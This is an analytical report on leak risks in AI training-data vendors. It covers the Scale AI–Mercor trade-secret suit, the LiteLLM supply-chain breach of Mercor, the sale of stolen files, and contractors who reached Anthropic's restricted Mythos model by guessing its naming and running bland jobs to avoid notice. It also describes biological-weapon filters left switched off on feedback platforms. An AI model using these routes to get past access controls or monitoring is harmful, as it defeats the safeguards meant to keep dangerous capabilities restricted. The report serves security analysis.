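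A vendor learns a lot about a customer by filling its orders. If a developer suddenly wants 300 chemists, its model is probably bad at chemistry, and if it cancels the order three months later, it may have solved the problem. Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's AI work and kept a seat on Scale AI's board. He must have had a good idea of what Scale AI's largest customers had been buying. Scale AI said that it would stay independent and protect its customers' data, and nobody has shown that Meta got any of that data, but restricting access to files would not remove what Wang already knew.

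Reuters reported that Google was Scale AI's largest customer and had planned to spend around $200 million there in 2025, so it had the most business to move. OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence that customers were afraid of Meta. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been winding down the relationship before the deal, and it was turning to Mercor for more specialized data. Meta's investment may only have given it another reason to finish leaving.

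The customers still shared vendors with their rivals, however. Dina reported that by July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all buying from Mercor. Meta was also a customer for a time, and was running the Instagram project through Mercor in the fall of 2025, only months after it bought into Scale AI. Leaving Scale AI protected the other developers from an owner with an interest in their plans, but it also helped concentrate those plans at Mercor, which attackers broke into in March 2026.

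### Scale AI's lawsuit against Mercor

On September 3, 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, who had managed Scale AI's customer relationships and had joined Mercor the month before. It accused Ling of downloading more than 100 documents to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. Scale AI claimed in its complaint that the documents would "amount to a roadmap for unfairly competing with Scale", according to Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025). Bort (2025), in *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*, reported that Scale AI sued Mercor for misusing trade secrets and Ling for breach of contract.

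Many of the documents concerned one large customer, which the complaint did not name. Scale AI alleged that Mercor recruited Ling to win more of that customer's business, and that while still working for Scale AI he met Foody and contacted the customer for Mercor. If this is true, the documents were valuable mainly because they described what a developer wanted to buy and how Scale AI planned to sell it.

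Surya Midha, a Mercor co-founder, confirmed that Ling had old files in a personal drive but said Mercor had never opened them. He told reporters that Mercor had offered six days earlier to have Ling destroy the files. The offer may have been sincere, but Scale AI had good reason to refuse it, because the files and their access records were also its evidence.

The suit appears to have led to a preliminary injunction. In April 2026, Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* reported that a federal judge in San Francisco had barred one data-labeling company from using, disclosing or destroying confidential information that it allegedly obtained when it interviewed and hired a rival's employee. Mealey's summary does not name the companies, but the court, the business and the hiring all match Scale AI's case, so this is probably the same dispute.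 A preliminary injunction applies only until the court decides the case, and there doesn't seem to have been a final judgment.

Ling was a manager, so the case is limited evidence about data workers. A rubric writer who moves from Scale AI to Mercor is unlikely to have 100 strategy documents. She will mostly take what she remembers, and another case shows how hard it is to stop a competitor from benefiting from that knowledge. xAI had accused OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for the second time. She reasoned that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

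The worker could still have broken her NDA, because Lin's ruling was about the hiring company. But people who write rubrics learn which criteria separate a good answer from a plausible one, and they will use that skill on the next project even if they don't mean to reveal anything. A vendor would find it very difficult to prove that a worker had used the first client's secrets and not just her own skill.

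### What an expert can give away

Expert projects can be safer because they need fewer people. If each worker has a 0.1% chance of leaking everything she sees, a project in which 10,000 crowdworkers do ten small tasks each would have ten leakers on average, while one in which 500 experts write ten rubrics each would have 0.5.

| | 10,000 crowdworkers | 500 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of leakers | 10 | 0.5 |
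| Expected share of tasks exposed | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share exposed by one leaker | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Chance that someone leaks the guidelines | 99.995% | 39% |

Leaks expose the same share of the developer's tasks on average with experts as with anonymous crowds, but they are rarer and larger. The guidelines are much more likely to stay secret with experts, even if experts are no more trustworthy than crowd workers. This advantage disappears in projects as large as OpenAI's biggest, with more than 10,000 contractors.

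Experts can also reveal more without copying anything. A chemist knows which kinds of reaction the model gets wrong and can probably guess why, whereas someone who outlined elbows for Remotasks had nothing to tell a competitor. Dzieza interviewed a worker with a master's degree in linguistics who had written three or four rubrics a week for about a year. Late in 2025, he found that the model could locate the right papers on every obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried, and he struggled to finish even one rubric a week. He could have told a rival roughly how quickly the model was improving in his field from his own output alone.

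Vendors reveal some information when they recruit, because they can't hire a specialist without saying what kind they need. One advertisement asked for experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor". A reader could reasonably conclude that some developer wanted its model to joke with teenagers, but couldn't tell which developer. Project Maven's labelers came from a general crowd, so Google didn't need to advertise for people who could recognize buildings from the air.

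An expert contractor may also see several developers' plans in a short time. While waiting for work from one vendor, contractors sign up with others, such as Handshake, Micro1 and Alignerr. A tax lawyer could write rubrics for one developer in March and for its competitor in May, and would be well placed to compare the two companies' plans. Image labelers also moved between platforms, but they rarely knew enough about the projects for this to matter.

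Against all this, the vendor has usually interviewed an expert on camera and checked her background, so it knows whom to punish. High pay gives her a reason to obey the rules, but only if she expects the work to last. Suppose a labeler earns $3 an hour more than she could elsewhere, works 40 hours a week and expects to stay for 50 weeks. If her vendor dismisses her, she loses:

$3 × 40 × 50 = $6,000

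A former banker who earns $50 an hour more than he could elsewhere, works 20 hours a week and expects the project to end in four weeks loses less:

$50 × 20 × 4 = $4,000

He would also lose his chance of later projects with the same vendor, though that matters less if he is unlikely to get one. Katya applied for dozens of jobs at Mercor and got three.

A professional reputation may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. A lawyer known for revealing clients' secrets would have trouble finding clients, but a screenwriter who tells a reporter about a miserable AI job might get sympathy from other screenwriters. Vendors also make it hard to build a reputation as a reliable data worker. One Mercor agreement allowed people to say only that they had provided expertise in some field "to improve models for a top AI lab". Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the self-driving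 car boom, told Dzieza that this secrecy gives developers something like pricing power, because raters who can't prove what they have done can't demand what they are worth. A worker who has kept secrets for three years also can't use that record when she applies to another vendor.

### Uploading files from past employers

Experts can bring other companies' secrets to an AI developer as well as leak the developer's own. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI and Handshake AI ask contractors for both the request they received from a boss or client and the file they produced in response, so that the model can learn from the whole assignment. WIRED described an example from an OpenAI presentation in which an employee of a luxury concierge company plans a week on a yacht in the Bahamas for a family who have never been there.

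Invented assignments tend to be too neat. Real ones can involve vague requests, missing figures and clients who change their minds, and a model meant to do office work has to cope with these. But most files from real assignments don't belong to the people who upload them. In American law, an employer normally owns what its employees write as part of their jobs, and the files may also contain the employer's trade secrets or its clients' private information.

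OpenAI's tool for removing private details, called "Superstar Scrubbing", can work well for the yacht trip, where mainly the family's name and the dates need hiding, but it works badly for a bank's analysis of a takeover. Even without the companies' names, the file still shows the price the buyer was willing to pay, and someone who follows the industry could probably identify the buyer. If the contractor also removes the prices, there isn't much left to learn from.

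The people who check the uploads may therefore push contractors to disclose more than they should. The Sunday Draft, a newsletter retelling a podcast episode, describes a contractor who tried to leave out sensitive details and was told by reviewers that the work was too vague. This is a secondhand story about one person, but it is plausible because reviewers can tell that a document is vague without knowing what the contractor promised a former employer.

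OpenAI could face lawsuits over the uploads. An intellectual property lawyer quoted in *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026) said the company was "putting itself at great risk". Under American law, a company can be liable for acquiring a trade secret if it has reason to know that the person supplying it had no right to share it. OpenAI would point to its scrubbing tool and its instructions to remove confidential material. A former employer might answer that OpenAI should expect some confidential files when it asks thousands of people for files from their old jobs. Judge Lin's reasoning would help OpenAI much less than it did against xAI, because OpenAI asked these contractors for documents and not just for a conversation about past work.

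The former employer is also in a worse position than a developer whose guidelines have leaked. Google had a contract with Scale AI and could demand that it lock the Bard files. A bank whose former analyst uploads an old spreadsheet has no contract with Handshake or OpenAI, and will probably never find out about the upload.

### Whether experts leak less

There is no good evidence that paid experts leak less than anonymous crowdworkers. Nobody has published a leak rate for either group, and the known cases show only that good pay doesn't prevent leaks. Reviewers on Project Lily earned more than $50 an hour, and their project produced one of the most complete leaks. More than 30 people, among them lawyers, scientists, designers and screenwriters, talked to Dzieza for *You Could Be Next*, and most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

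Dividing the 30 sources by Mercor's 30,000 weekly contractors gives a meaningless rate of 0.1%, because some of the 30 worked for other vendors and a reporter stops looking for sources when the story is finished. The share of Sama's labelers who talked to TIME, four out of about three dozen, is much higher but has the same problem.

The known cases probably also undercount experts' leaks, because an expert can leak a secret in conversation and leave no record. For example, a chemist might tell a friend at a rival company that a model can't handle a certain kind of reaction. A journalist is more likely to learn of a leak like a labeler's Roomba photograph, which can still be found in a Facebook group three years after it was posted. Even if reporters heard from experts less often, then, the developers' secrets might be no safer.

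The closest comparison is between low-paid and well-paid contractors at Mercor, who worked under similar promises of secrecy. Lindsay described the $16 Instagram project to Dzieza in detail, including the deleted Slack channels. Chris gave away much less about the screenplay project, which he had found relatively pleasant and well paid. He didn't name the client or say what the company planned to do with his script, perhaps because he was more careful or because he didn't know.

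## The Mercor breach and the access to Claude Mythos, spring 2026

In late March 2026, attackers got into Mercor through a free piece of software that thousands of other companies also used, rather than through a leak by a contractor. About two weeks later, a private online group gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. The group used a contractor's access and, reportedly, information stolen from Mercor.

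### A tainted update to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source library, ready-made code that programs use to send requests to many companies' AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) puts its downloads at 97 million a month. Programs often download the newest version of such libraries automatically, so anyone who can publish a new version can run code on a huge number of computers.

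A hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a scanner that companies use to look for security weaknesses, and through it obtained the login details of a LiteLLM maintainer. It then published two versions of LiteLLM that contained malicious code. The code in one version ran when a program loaded the library, while the code in the other ran whenever the programming language Python started on the machine, even for a program unrelated to AI. Both versions collected passwords and access keys, including keys to cloud storage and databases, and sent them to the attackers.

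The tainted versions were available for about 40 minutes. At the library's average rate, that is enough time for:

97,000,000 ÷ (30 × 24 × 60) × 40 ≈ 90,000 downloads

The number of tainted copies was probably lower, because many programs require a particular older version. A company that waited a day before installing any update would have avoided the tainted version, but waiting also leaves it exposed for longer when an update fixes a real flaw.

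Mercor confirmed on March 31 that the attack had affected it. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called this the first official disclosure by a victim of TeamPCP's campaign. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026). That is probably true, but few of the others can have worked on confidential projects for several competing AI developers.

### Who took the data

Someone could have used the stolen keys to enter Mercor's systems, but the theft of the keys doesn't show who used them. According to SecurityWeek, a group using the name Lapsus$ listed Mercor on its leak site on a Monday, probably March 30, and put the data up for auction. Lapsus$ is an older extortion gang known for tricking people into giving up their passwords, which is very different from planting code in a library. Nolan wrote that it wasn't clear how the gang got the data, and Mercor didn't answer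 her questions about the gang's claims.

The simplest explanation is that TeamPCP gave or sold the keys to Lapsus$. Researchers at the security firm Wiz said the two groups had recently begun working together, and TeamPCP had publicly said it wanted extortion groups as partners. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* presents as fact that Lapsus$ chose Mercor deliberately and got in through the LiteLLM compromise. But TeamPCP could have taken the data itself and left the selling to Lapsus$, and anyone can sell stolen files under a well-known gang's name. This matters to Mercor's clients because each additional group that handled the files may have kept a copy.

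### What the thieves claim to have

| Source | Account of the breach |
|---|---|
| Mercor | The LiteLLM attack affected it; it contained the incident and hired outside investigators |
| The sellers | More than 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents |
| Court filings | Names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people; recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers |

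The claim that the breach exposed about four terabytes of data seems to come from Lapsus$. SecurityWeek and Nolan both attribute the figure to the group, and SecurityWeek noted that Mercor had not confirmed it. The Next Web says Mercor itself found this, which seems to be a mistake. As the seller, Lapsus$ had an obvious reason to exaggerate. It did publish samples, which according to Nolan appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples are decent evidence that someone took internal files, but not that the files amount to four terabytes.

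The total size is also a poor guide to what the developers lost. About 72% of the claimed data is video and identity documents. A 50-page set of guidelines is roughly a megabyte, so a thousand sets would take up one gigabyte, about 0.02% of the total. The files most valuable to a rival could be too small to show up in the sellers' list.

Nobody has publicly established that the thieves got such files. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach compromised customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The Next Web, citing WIRED, says it may have exposed how developers choose data, label it and plan their training. The Slack samples make this more plausible, because workers discussed their tasks in the project channels. The screenshots that Mercor's monitoring software took to check on workers might also show the prompt and both answers from a comparison task.

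### Meta paused and the others stayed

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely and gave no public explanation. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running. Anthropic had made no public comment by April 4. According to The Next Web, Google was assessing the damage.

The pause immediately hurt people who had nothing to do with the breach. WIRED reported that contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours. Independent contractors normally have no right to pay for idle time, so someone working 40 hours a week at the $16 hourly rate Mercor had set for the Instagram work would lose $640 a week. Mercor had told the workers on Chordus so little that they would have found it hard to decide whether to wait or look for other work.

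Mercor recovered quickly. In July 2026 Dina said the breach had lost it Meta as a customer, but by then the company was telling investors that it had at least one term sheet, a written outline of an investment, at a $20 billion valuation. The talks were at an early stage and might not have led to a deal. Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $500 million in September 2025 to $2 billion in June 2026, three months after the breach. Most of that money goes to contractors, but fourfold growth is still hard to reconcile with a general loss of trust.

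The other developers had practical reasons to stay. Leaving Mercor wouldn't get any files back, and a new vendor would need time to recruit and train thousands of specialists. The obvious replacements, Scale AI and Surge AI, weren't clearly safer, given the files left open in 2025. Meta's rivals had another reason to avoid Scale AI because Meta owned a stake in it, but that stake gave Meta a large vendor to turn to when it stopped using Mercor.

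### The contractors' lawsuits

Lisa Gill, who lives in Hawaii, sued Mercor in federal court in Northern California on April 1, the day after the company confirmed the breach. HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions in that court during April, all brought by independent contractors who found work through the platform. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports at least seven by April 23. Hausfeld, the law firm behind a suit filed on April 21, gives its account of the theft in *Mercor Data Breach*.

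Gill argues that Mercor relied on outside software without monitoring it properly. Mercor can answer that the same update affected thousands of other companies and was available for less than an hour. The plaintiffs may have a better argument about storage, because even if Mercor couldn't have stopped the tainted update, it chose to keep interviews, identity documents and Social Security numbers, and it chose how much of this data someone with stolen keys could reach.

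At least one lawsuit makes a claim that does not depend on the breach. It alleges that Mercor collected background checks and other vetting data on applicants and shared them with partners in violation of federal regulations, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*.

None of the suits appears to have produced a judgment or settlement by early December 2026. If Mercor's contracts require private arbitration and bar class actions, as HumanSignal's do, the company could try to have the cases split up and moved out of court. That would help Mercor, because few contractors would bring a claim alone over a stolen Social Security number that nobody has misused yet. But a thief may use the number years later, and contractors can't replace their faces or recorded voices.

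### Why one break-in can expose several developers

One set of stolen keys at Mercor could in principle give an attacker access to the projects of all four developers. To see how sharing a vendor changes the risk, suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year, and a break-in exposes all of that vendor's clients. The four developers could each use a separate vendor or all share one.

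| | Four separate vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of developers exposed in a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one is exposed | 18.5% | 5% |
| Chance that all four are exposed | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 20 |

On these assumptions, sharing a vendor does not make a developer's own secrets less safe. It could make them safer, if a large vendor can afford better security than four small ones. But the chance of a break-in would probably rise above 5%, because a vendor with four famous clients is a more attractive target. At 10%, the expected number of exposed developers would double to 0.4. The stolen files would also be more useful to a buyer, who could compare the developers' plans and see where each is spending its money.

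Developers use several vendors at once. A developer with three vendors has a 14.3% chance that at least one will be broken into during the year, but each break-in exposes only part of the developer's work. Dividing work between vendors makes leaks more frequent but smaller, as does dividing tasks among crowd workers.

The methods that hide projects from workers do little against an intruder. A codename can keep 10,000 people from learning who the client is, but the vendor has to record which developer to bill for each project, and someone with access to its database might be able to look that up. Separate Slack channels also don't help much if the intruder can read all of them. A vendor could store each client's projects in separate systems with separate keys, so that an intruder who stole one client's keys would reach only that client's work. It isn't publicly known how far Mercor had done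 this.

The same concentration exists among the vendors' own suppliers. The Next Web reports that the earlier Trivy attack compromised the cloud software environments of more than 1,000 companies, and that the European Union's cybersecurity team traced a breach of the European Commission to the same campaign. A developer could spread its work among three vendors and still find that all three had installed the same compromised library.

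### The group that reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. In tests, the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and written working attacks on them. Anthropic withheld it from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions about 40 other organizations.

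A handful of people in a private online forum got access on the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on April 21. They met in a Discord channel for finding out about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter, as well as screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that somebody in the group could use the model.

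One member of the group reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and so had valid access to some of the company's systems. The group reportedly combined that access with knowledge of how Anthropic named its earlier models, which let them guess where to find the new one. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says this knowledge came from the Mercor breach.

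If so, this is the first publicly known case of someone using the stolen Mercor data against a Mercor client, and it came about a week after the auction listing. The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for the access itself, because it depends on Bloomberg's reporting and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the link. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the information as leaked earlier by another group, so the forum's members may never have had the Mercor files themselves. A contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models might also have learned the company's naming habits at work.

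The thieves at Mercor were outsiders, as far as anyone knows, and needed stolen keys to get in, whereas the Mythos group had an insider with a legitimate login. A security team would find the insider much harder to notice, because Anthropic pays contractors to test its models. According to Tom's Hardware, the group gave Mythos simple jobs, such as making websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them.

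A hard-to-guess name is weak protection because it only works against people who have never seen the other names, and a contractor has usually seen several. A better system checks each time whether the person is allowed to use that model. With such a check, the insider could not have opened Mythos even if they had known exactly where it was.

Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic didn't address this claim in its statement.

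David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His point about numbers is sound but doesn't fit this case well, since the reported route was through a contractor that evaluates models, not a partner. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group had got in, China had already done so. He offered no support for that claim, and the group's success with a helpful insider is weak evidence of what a foreign government could do without one.

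The files that Anthropic had left unsecured in March also mentioned Mythos, so the group had reason to start looking before the announcement.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Anthropic gave more detail about contractors' access in a risk report on August 14. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident from the report that looks very much like the one Bloomberg reported. In April, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The contractors could reach such models for several weeks, and Mythos for about two of them.

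The Next Web's account doesn't connect this incident to the Discord group, but the dates match. April 7 to April 21 is two weeks, and a reporter's request for comment would count as an outside tip. The longer period before Mythos was available would also fit the source's claim about other unreleased models. If this is the same case, more than one contractor was involved, the group's route probably predated the Mythos announcement, and knowledge of Anthropic's naming habits only helped with the last step. In April, The Next Web called the access a vendor's security failure as much as a failure by Anthropic to govern its model. The August account puts more of the responsibility on Anthropic, because the flaw was in the platforms it used to collect human feedback.

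Anthropic closed the route on the day it got the tip, and stopped the access within 90 minutes. The contractors didn't take the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it) or reach customers' data. But they could use Mythos without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched them off, along with the system that logged suspicious requests. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, far more than the few who misused the key. They produced around 133 million exchanges, roughly 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers.

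Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during those 11 months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors assigned to provoke harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. The result is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but it is weaker evidence about a careful attacker on a red team, because that person's requests would look like other red-teamers' and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts.

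Anthropic left the vetting to its vendors, and it concluded that many of them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. Before April 2026, someone who wanted help with a weapon could probably have gotten a red-teaming job through one of those vendors. If one in 10,000 of the people with access had bad intentions, five such people would have had valid logins.

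## What leaked training material is worth

Within days of the Mercor leak, Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, described it as "billions and billions of value and a major national security issue." His post was quoted by ajing, a blogger who relied on second-hand reports about the stolen files. Tan thought training data from every major developer was now available to China. TBPN Digest's *Mercor data breach exposes candidate profiles tied to PII and video* (2026), which covered the remark on April 2, added that each such incident could cut the best closed models' lead over open ones by months. The people selling the files reportedly asked for far less than Tan's estimate, $1 million.

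### What "billions" could mean

Tan didn't explain the figure, and it can't be what developers had paid Mercor for the data. Mercor's revenue was running at $500 million a year in September 2025 and had reportedly reached $1 billion a year around the time of the breach. Suppose it had earned at the higher rate for all seven months from September to March, and at the lower rate for the whole year before that:

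7/12 × $1 billion + $500 million ≈ $1.1 billion

The true total must be smaller, because the company was growing throughout, and nobody has shown that the thieves took everything.

The data could still be worth more to a rival than it cost to make. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. If stolen data let a developer with that budget get the same results with 1% less computing, the developer would save $190 million. The data would have to cut computing by more than 10% to be worth $2 billion, and the Chinese developers Tan had in mind probably have much smaller budgets.

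Kannegieter makes a more careful case for a high value in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Kannegieter, a Yale law student who used to work at an AI startup, argues that models keep improving in fields like radiology and corporate law partly because developers pay experts for data that isn't on the web. If rivals can take that data, a developer loses an advantage and has less reason to pay for more. Kannegieter expects companies close behind the leaders, especially in China, to try to get it, but concedes that outsiders don't know how much training data was in the files and suggests that the breach may matter most as proof that such thefts are possible.

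### Sixteen hours of Mercor's payroll

Kannegieter compares the $1 million asking price with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor was paying its contractors every day:

$1,000,000 ÷ $1,500,000 × 24 hours = 16 hours

A buyer would therefore pay about as much for all the files as Mercor paid its contractors every sixteen hours. By August, when the payroll had passed $4 million a day, the same amount covered less than six hours of pay. If the files held a tenth of the work from the six months before the breach, paying people to redo it would cost around $27 million at the earlier rate.

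This is a replacement cost, which doesn't measure how much a buyer's model will improve. A developer whose model already passes the tasks gains nothing from them. If another developer could get the same improvement from $2 million of other data, the stolen files would save it $2 million, not $27 million.

The $1 million was an asking price, and nobody has reported a sale, so it doesn't measure the benefit either. Thieves have to sell cheaply because a buyer can't inspect the files properly, can't sue if they turn out to be junk, and takes a legal risk by using them. The offer was also nonexclusive, so several rivals could have bought the same files. Two founders told Barber and Denain that, for data sold legally, exclusive data costs four to five times as much as nonexclusive data. A thief can't convincingly promise exclusivity, because the buyer can't know whether the thief has kept a copy.

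Eight months after the leak, there is no public evidence that any developer has used the material, which is one argument that it was worth little. Another is that rivals can instead use published rubrics and tests, buy from the same vendors, or train on a leading model's answers. How good those substitutes are depends on the kind of material.

### Finished training examples

Finished examples are the easiest leaked material to use, because they can go almost directly into training. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, showed that a small set can be very useful. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then picked 1,000, mostly by dropping questions that either of two existing models could answer and choosing from the rest across many subjects, with a preference for long reasoning.

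Training an open model on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. It raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 8 of 30 problems to 15. The score rose to 17 when the researchers also made the model reason longer by adding the word "Wait" where it would have stopped.

Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain, while 1,000 chosen at random did much worse than the carefully selected 1,000. A thief who copied a developer's final set would benefit from that selection without having to do it. But the experiment also supports the low estimate of what leaked material is worth. The reasoning in the examples came from Gemini, through a service open to outsiders, and Muennighoff and colleagues published the whole set. The model presumably also knew most of the mathematics already, since 1,000 examples are too few to teach it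 from scratch.

The data used in Mercor's own experiments is closer to what a leak from a vendor might contain. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported in January that training on fewer than 1,000 examples nearly doubled an open model's score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. A month later, *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported that training on almost 2,000 tasks had put a model built on Zhipu's GLM 4.7 at the top of the test's corporate law ranking. In September Mercor (2026) trained Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks. The share of APEX-Agents tasks it completed at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%.

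Mercor sells this data and made both the training tasks and the test, so the gains on a real bank's work would probably be smaller. Surge AI reports that training a model on office tasks also made it better at programming, but it is also a vendor with an interest in the result. Still, 11 percentage points from fewer than 2,000 tasks is a large improvement, and a rival that had stolen the tasks would be tempted to use them.

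The rival would save no more than the market price of the tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, so 1,928 of them would cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million. Chinese prices are similar. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for an item that records a user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400) for a complete piece of office work.

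Training on the tasks also costs money. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task. At that rate, the computing for 1,928 tasks would cost $4.6 million, more than the tasks themselves. Stealing the tasks would cut the combined cost of tasks and computing by 8% if the tasks were cheap and by 45% if they were expensive.

Tasks also wear out. In training by trial and error, a model attempts the same task several times and learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. If every attempt gets the same score, it learns nothing. Suppose a leading model succeeds 99% of the time and makes 16 attempts. The chance that at least one fails is:

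1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 15%

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a developer might drop a task once its model passes it about 70% of the time. A weaker model that passes 30% of the time has a more than 99% chance of a mixed result, so the same task can be the right difficulty for a rival. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the best, so files a few months old might suit it well.

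Developers also buy working copies of websites such as DoorDash so that models can practice placing orders. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that these copies often cost about $20,000 each and that developers reuse them for later models, so they stay useful longer than some other training material.

### Rubrics

A stolen rubric is worth little if a model could have written one just as good. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI. They had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A second model then checked an answer against the criteria, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned:

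reward = Σ(weight × met) ÷ Σ(weight), where "met" is 1 or 0

The four labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. If a rubric had one criterion of each kind, an answer that met the essential one and avoided the pitfall but missed the other two would score 1.9 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.66. Another version that showed the judging model the whole rubric and asked for a single grade worked better overall.

The researchers used that second version to compare rubrics from different sources. They trained a small open model on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a public medical test with rubrics written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others.

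| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A model's grade, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A model's grade, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The doctors' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote when given a good answer, and the 1.1-point difference could be chance. Without the good answers, the model's rubrics did about four points worse. This suggests that the experts' answers are worth more to a thief than their rubrics, because a rival with the answers could produce its own rubrics cheaply. Using the answers for imitation gave the worst result in the table.

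This may not hold for the strongest models. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics from much better models, but a leading developer needs criteria for work that no model does well yet. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that people still wrote most rubrics and that developers mainly bought human data. Developers would have little reason to pay experts' rates if rubrics written by a model met their needs as well.

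Ordinary rubrics are easy to get legally. Gunjal and colleagues published rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method for building rubrics from web material. It also cites an experiment in which rubrics and checkable answers together worked better than either alone, so rubrics can be useful even to a developer that already has plenty of mathematics problems.

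A developer's private rubrics may include a history of corrections that public rubrics lack. ajing reports that one rubric in the Mercor files existed in more than 12 dated copies, from August 2025 to January 2026, and argues that a competitor with a single copy would miss what the developer had learned while revising it. But a thief with all the copies could compare them and see which criteria had failed. This assumes that second-hand reports about the files are accurate.

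### Test questions

Training on stolen test questions raises a model's score without necessarily making the model better, but some developers want the score anyway. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes Chinese data vendors that sell sets of practice questions from the same source as a benchmark. The buyer might impress investors with its score, but its engineers could no longer use the test to tell whether the model had improved.

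When a test leaks, its owner bears most of the loss. ajing points out that any model trained on Mercor's exposed benchmarks would score artificially high on them. Replacing a 480-task test at $200 to $2,000 a task would cost $96,000 to $960,000, and the new scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones.

Public tests can become unreliable without theft. According to ajing, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after models began to reproduce the official solutions word for word. Huxiu adds that 59.4% of a sample of 138 problems had real faults. Keeping a test private prevents this copying but not the faults, so a leak removes the main reason for keeping it private.

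### Guidelines, unreleased outputs, plans and names

| Material | Who could use it | When it goes stale | Legal alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished examples | Developers a few months behind | When their models pass most of the tasks | Vendors and open datasets |
| Rubrics | Developers near the frontier | When models meet the criteria | Public sets, or a model with good reference answers |
| Guidelines | Rivals and attackers | At the next major revision | Developers' published principles, which have less detail |
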